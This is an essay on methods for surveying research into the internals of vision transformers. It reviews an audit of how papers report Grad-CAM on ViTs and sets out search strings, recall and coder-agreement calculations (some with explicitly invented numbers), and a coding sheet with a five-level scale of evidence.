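Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, which a convolutional network already has. In a ViT, the researcher has to choose what to use as the grid, such as the token vectors before attention, the attention weights or the output of an MLP block. Wall and colleagues list six usable places in each layer and two ways of averaging the gradients. For the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, that makes 6 × 12 × 2 = 144 possible heatmaps of one image. On a photograph of a terrier, some of them highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some were nearly blank. A report of using Grad-CAM on a ViT is therefore incomplete unless it gives the layer, the place within it and the averaging method.

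To find out how often papers say more than that, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for

```
("Grad-CAM" OR "Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping")
AND ("Vision Transformer" OR "ViT")
```

with results limited to 2021 onwards. They kept papers available from three sources: the Computer Vision Foundation's open-access site, the NeurIPS conference proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates. They screened these by hand, added earlier papers whose methods the surveyed papers relied on, and ended with 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT.

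They read all 175 papers and coded each for venue, year, task, architecture, the role of Grad-CAM, the kind of work it cites, where its method came from and the detail it reports. The table shows their main result.

| Support given for using Grad-CAM on a ViT | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Explains the adaptation, or states whose adaptation it uses | 26 | 15% |
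| Cites research on ViTs without saying that it uses the method | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Cites nothing | 13 | 7% |

In 77% of the papers, the heatmaps served only as illustrations. Another 13% used them as a working part of a larger method, and 10% used them for quantitative analysis.

A systematic survey would benefit from adopting the distinction between citing a method and using it. For example, a paper on sparse autoencoders may cite three naming procedures without applying any of them, so counting citations would overstate how often they are used.

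Wall and colleagues describe the corpus as a bounded snapshot. The choice of venues leaves out most preprints and many specialist journals, and the 2026 count is incomplete. Many papers gave so little detail that the coders had to infer what the researchers had done. The audit checks whether papers specify their method and doesn't test whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

The reporting has two further weaknesses. Wall and colleagues don't say how many records Google Scholar returned before they filtered by venue, so readers can't tell how many were removed to reach 175. They also report no measure of agreement between coders. They did publish the whole coding table, which lets readers check the totals. For example, the main text counts one paper that adopts the heatmap method from *Plug-and-Play VQA*, but the supplement lists two.

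### Question and inclusion rule

A survey of mechanistic research could list the internal parts of trained vision transformers that researchers have made claims about, and the evidence for each claim. Sawant and Krejčí set their limits by population, concept and context, and the same scheme works here. The population would be trained transformers that take patches of images or video as tokens. The concept would be a claim about a component or representation inside the model, and the context would be any work made public since the original ViT paper of 2020.

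Two people have to be able to apply the rule in the same way. Sawant and Krejčí admit related architectures "when methodologically relevant", which leaves the decision to whoever is screening. Worked examples would help more:

- A heatmap of what one attention head contributes to the output is in, because it describes the head.
- A Grad-CAM picture that shows only where a model looked in an X-ray is out.
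- A new architecture with a table of retrained variants is out, unless the paper also examines what the trained parts do.
- A study of CLIP is out if it uses only a convolutional encoder.

Hybrid networks can stay in with a label, so that a reader can remove them from the counts.

### Sources and search string

Searching only conference proceedings would miss much of this literature. Joseph published her maps of patch-level predictions in an online post, and many of the 2026 studies are preprints. The team would also need to search a preprint server, Google Scholar and at least one research forum, alongside the proceedings of the main vision and machine-learning conferences and their workshops. Tricco and colleagues explicitly allow blogs and websites as evidence.

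A starting string for titles and abstracts might be:

```
("vision transformer*" OR "video transformer*" OR ViT OR CLIP
 OR DINO* OR Swin OR "masked autoencoder*")
AND
(mechanistic OR interpret* OR circuit* OR neuron*
 OR "attention head*" OR "query-key" OR registers
 OR "residual stream" OR "sparse autoencoder*" OR transcoder*
 OR "linear probe*" OR "activation patching")
```

An asterisk stands for any word ending, though databases handle it differently. The first group of terms covers the models, and the second covers research on their internals. The table shows the results of applying the second group to six titles that a search for "mechanistic" alone would miss.

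| Title | Matching terms in the second group |
|---|---|
| *Vision Transformers Need Registers* | registers |
| *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* | query-key |
| *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* | neuron |
| *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* | interpret, neuron |
| *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* | none |
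| *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* | none |

Even the longer search string does not match the last two titles. The team could still find those papers by searching abstracts, if they contain one of the terms, or by following the references in papers it already has.

The word also brings in papers that need a closer look. One of the 175 papers in the Grad-CAM audit, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, has "mechanistic interpretability" in its subtitle. According to Wall and colleagues, it computes heatmaps from activations in an image encoder but doesn't fully specify where in the encoder those activations come from. Someone would have to read the paper to decide whether it makes a claim about the encoder's parts.

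Some obvious search terms are better left out because they return too many irrelevant papers. "Ablation" describes one of the field's main methods, but in computer vision an "ablation study" usually means retraining a new design without one of its features, and a large share of papers include one. "CLIP" also returns papers about video clips, and "circuit" returns papers about computer hardware, but leaving out either term would miss too many relevant papers, so the screeners have to remove the irrelevant results by hand.

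### Estimating what the search misses

One test is recall, the share of relevant papers that a search finds. Nobody has the full list of relevant papers, so the team tests the search on a set it already knows:

recall = known papers found / known papers

The numbers here are invented, for a set of 20 known papers:

| Search | Known papers found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic" with the model names | 8 of 20 | 40% |
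| The full string | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| The full string plus reference lists | 18 of 20 | 90% |

Twenty known papers give only a rough estimate of recall. If the search finds 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97%. The known papers have to be different from the ones that suggested the search terms. "Query-key" is in the example search string because of Pan and colleagues' title, so finding that paper is no evidence that the string works. The set should also include video studies, work on Swin and posts outside the usual venues, because recall on 20 famous CLIP papers could be high even if the search misses whole subjects.

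A second test uses two separate searches to estimate how many relevant papers exist. In another invented example, a database search finds 60 relevant papers, a search through reference lists finds 50, and 30 papers are in both. The database search therefore found 30 of the other search's 50 papers, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant papers, then its 60 papers imply a total of

N = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

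The two searches together found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different papers, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a paper found by one is no more or less likely than any other to turn up in the second. Papers on famous models will probably break this assumption, because they are easy to find in databases and also appear in many reference lists. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. In an extreme case, 40 further papers might escape both searches because they use unfamiliar vocabulary and cite little of this literature. The true total would then be 140, but the formula would still give 100.

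Searches aimed at different subjects cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one search mainly targets CLIP and the other mainly targets DINO, they might share only 10 papers, and the formula would give 300. The estimate is therefore best used as a warning that the team should keep searching if the result is far above the number of papers found. A close match doesn't prove that the search is complete.

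### Screening and agreement between coders

Two people should screen every title and abstract, then the full text of each remaining paper, without seeing each other's decisions. At two minutes per abstract, 600 records would take each person 20 hours, which is manageable for a small team. They should start with a trial batch, because the first disagreements usually show where the inclusion rule is unclear.

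These are invented decisions on 100 papers:

| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A includes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A excludes | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 papers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder includes 30% of the papers. If they chose at random at that rate, they would both include 9% and both exclude 49%, and so agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually achieve:

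κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

The correction for chance matters because relevant papers are rare in most searches, and two coders can then agree on most papers without including any of the same ones. Suppose each coder includes 10 of the 100 papers, with none in common. They still agree on the 80 papers that both excluded, so plain agreement is again 80%. Chance agreement is now 82%, which makes kappa −0.11.

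The team should calculate kappa for each important field, not just one for the whole project, because coders may agree on which model a study used and disagree about what it showed. The team should also read through the disagreements. If most of them concern heatmap papers, the rule needs another worked example. A language model could replace one screener, but the team would have to report this under JBI's guidance and should check a sample of the records it rejected.

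### Four ways to arrange the studies

Research on typographic attacks shows how much a survey's arrangement matters. Hufe and colleagues removed attention heads to weaken these attacks, Żukowska and colleagues steered components chosen from a circuit of connections, and Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto the misleading words.

A survey arranged by *method* would put these studies in separate chapters on head ablation, circuit discovery and neuron editing. That is convenient for someone choosing a tool, but it makes it harder to see that the three groups worked on the same failure, and a reader might never compare their explanations.

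Arranging the survey by *behaviour* would group studies of the same behaviour. This suits research with a clear task, such as reading text or comparing two objects, but Raghu and colleagues' comparison of layers or a general dictionary of features would not fit naturally under any one behaviour.

A survey organised by *model family* would put all three under CLIP. This would show CLIP's dominance and discourage readers from applying CLIP results to DINO, but it would split up research on anything the families share. Darcet and colleagues' study of registers, for example, would need an entry under each of three families.

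Arranging the survey by *component* puts competing claims about the same part next to each other. The conflicting results on registers, for example, would be easy to see. But circuits and sparse features can extend over many components, so they need separate rows.

A survey of what each part of a ViT does is best organised mainly by component. The other three arrangements can be columns in the same spreadsheet, so a reader interested in video or typographic attacks can sort by them.

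### The coding sheet

The form that Sawant and Krejčí developed has no field for whether a study's evidence is causal. A more useful sheet would have one row per claim and record the details that have changed conclusions in this field:

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights, size, training objective and data | CLIP and DINO often give different results |
| Component | Layer, token type, and head, neuron, feature or connection | CLS and patch vectors behave differently in early layers |
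| Intervention | The replacement value, and whether later layers receive the change | Zeros exaggerated how much DINOv3 needs its registers' content |
| Control | What the researchers changed for comparison | Removing random heads can also raise accuracy on Waterbirds |
| Images | How many, and whether they also served to choose the component | A circuit can fit the images used to find it |
| Measure | Metric, chance level, and scores before and after | A fall of 20 points means different things on different tasks |
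| Claim | The kind of evidence, on the scale described next | Finding information doesn't show that the model uses it |
| Materials | Code, weights and data | Others may want to repeat the test |

These fields can also replace an overall quality score. A study could score 7 out of 10 because it had a weak control or because it used too few images, and a reader who cares about only one of these problems couldn't tell which one lowered the score.

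### A scale of claims

The claim field could use five levels:

- *Observed*: the researchers recorded a regular pattern in activations, attention or weights.
- *Decodable*: a probe or similar tool can read a property from the component.
- *Necessary*: removing or replacing the component impairs a behaviour more than a suitable control does.
- *Sufficient*: the component preserves the behaviour when the rest is ablated, or produces it when copied into another run.
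- *Predicts new cases*: the explanation correctly predicts results on images, tasks or models that played no part in forming it.

The levels run roughly from weaker to stronger evidence, but a claim can meet one level without meeting the earlier ones. For example, if two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient without being necessary. Coders should therefore judge each level separately and distinguish "not tested" from "tested and failed", because an empty cell could mean either.

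Applied to three studies, the scale gives the following table. A dash means that the study didn't test the level for that component.

| Component | Study | Observed | Decodable | Necessary | Sufficient | Predicts new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key weights | Pan and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CLS vector | Hufe and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Attention heads | Hufe and colleagues | Yes | – | In part | – | Yes |
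| Connections | Żukowska and colleagues | – | – | In part | In part | In part |

The study by Hufe and colleagues needs two rows, one for the CLS vector and one for the attention heads. Its probes read the written word from the CLS vector, so they support a claim about that vector but not about any single head. Removing the heads weakened word recognition without destroying it, so the heads only partly meet the "necessary" criterion. The gain on photographs with handwritten notes counts as a new case because the researchers selected the heads using different images.

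Żukowska and colleagues partly meet "sufficient" because their circuits preserve accuracy on one class while the rest of the network still carries the background. Their merged circuits are a new test, but only of two circuits together. Another coder might give a plain "yes", and a written reason for each code would let readers see why the codes differ.

With a few hundred rows, the team could group this table by component and give the number and names of the studies in each cell. It should count independent research groups as well as papers, because five papers from one laboratory on the same CLIP model are weaker support than five from different laboratories on different models.

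### Preprints, duplicates and metrics

Leaving out preprints would make a survey of this field badly out of date, but including them means accepting results that no reviewer has checked. The team can record each paper's publication status in the sheet and produce the main table with and without preprints. If a conclusion depends on the preprints, the team should state that in the survey.

One study may exist as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, sometimes under different titles. The team should give all versions one identifier, code the latest and note any change in the results. Unmatched duplicates inflate the estimate of the total. If 10 of the 30 shared papers in the earlier example had different titles in the two searches, the apparent overlap would fall to 20, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

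Separate papers may also rely on the same trained network. For example, Korznikov and colleagues analysed sparse autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues had released, so their paper doesn't provide evidence from separately trained autoencoders.

Results reported in different metrics are harder to compare. A fall in accuracy from 70% to 50% reduces a model to chance on a task with two equally likely answers, but leaves most of its ability intact on a task with 1,000. Even metrics with the same name may be calculated differently. For example, the published values of the monosemanticity score don't seem to come from its printed formula. The team shouldn't average such numbers. It can record whether each result clearly differed from the control in the same study, and readers who want the size of the effect can look up the original scores.

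### Keeping the survey current

The team could repeat the searches every six months and note the date and the number of new records each time. These numbers could go in the optional boxes for updates in the flow diagram that JBI recommends.

Some search terms, such as "transcoder", would not have been on anyone's list in 2021. When the team adds a new term, it has to search all earlier years for it too. Otherwise, the table will show research on the subject starting on the day the term was added. If the definition of a code changes, the team also has to recheck the existing rows.

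The checklist may also change. *Update to the PRISMA guidelines for network meta-analyses and scoping reviews* (2025) sets out a plan to collect possible new items, partly because automation and other methods have developed since 2018. A team starting now should check for a revised version before it fixes its protocol. After that, it should keep a dated copy of the coding table for each update of the survey, so that readers can trace a claim about a gap to the searches behind it.
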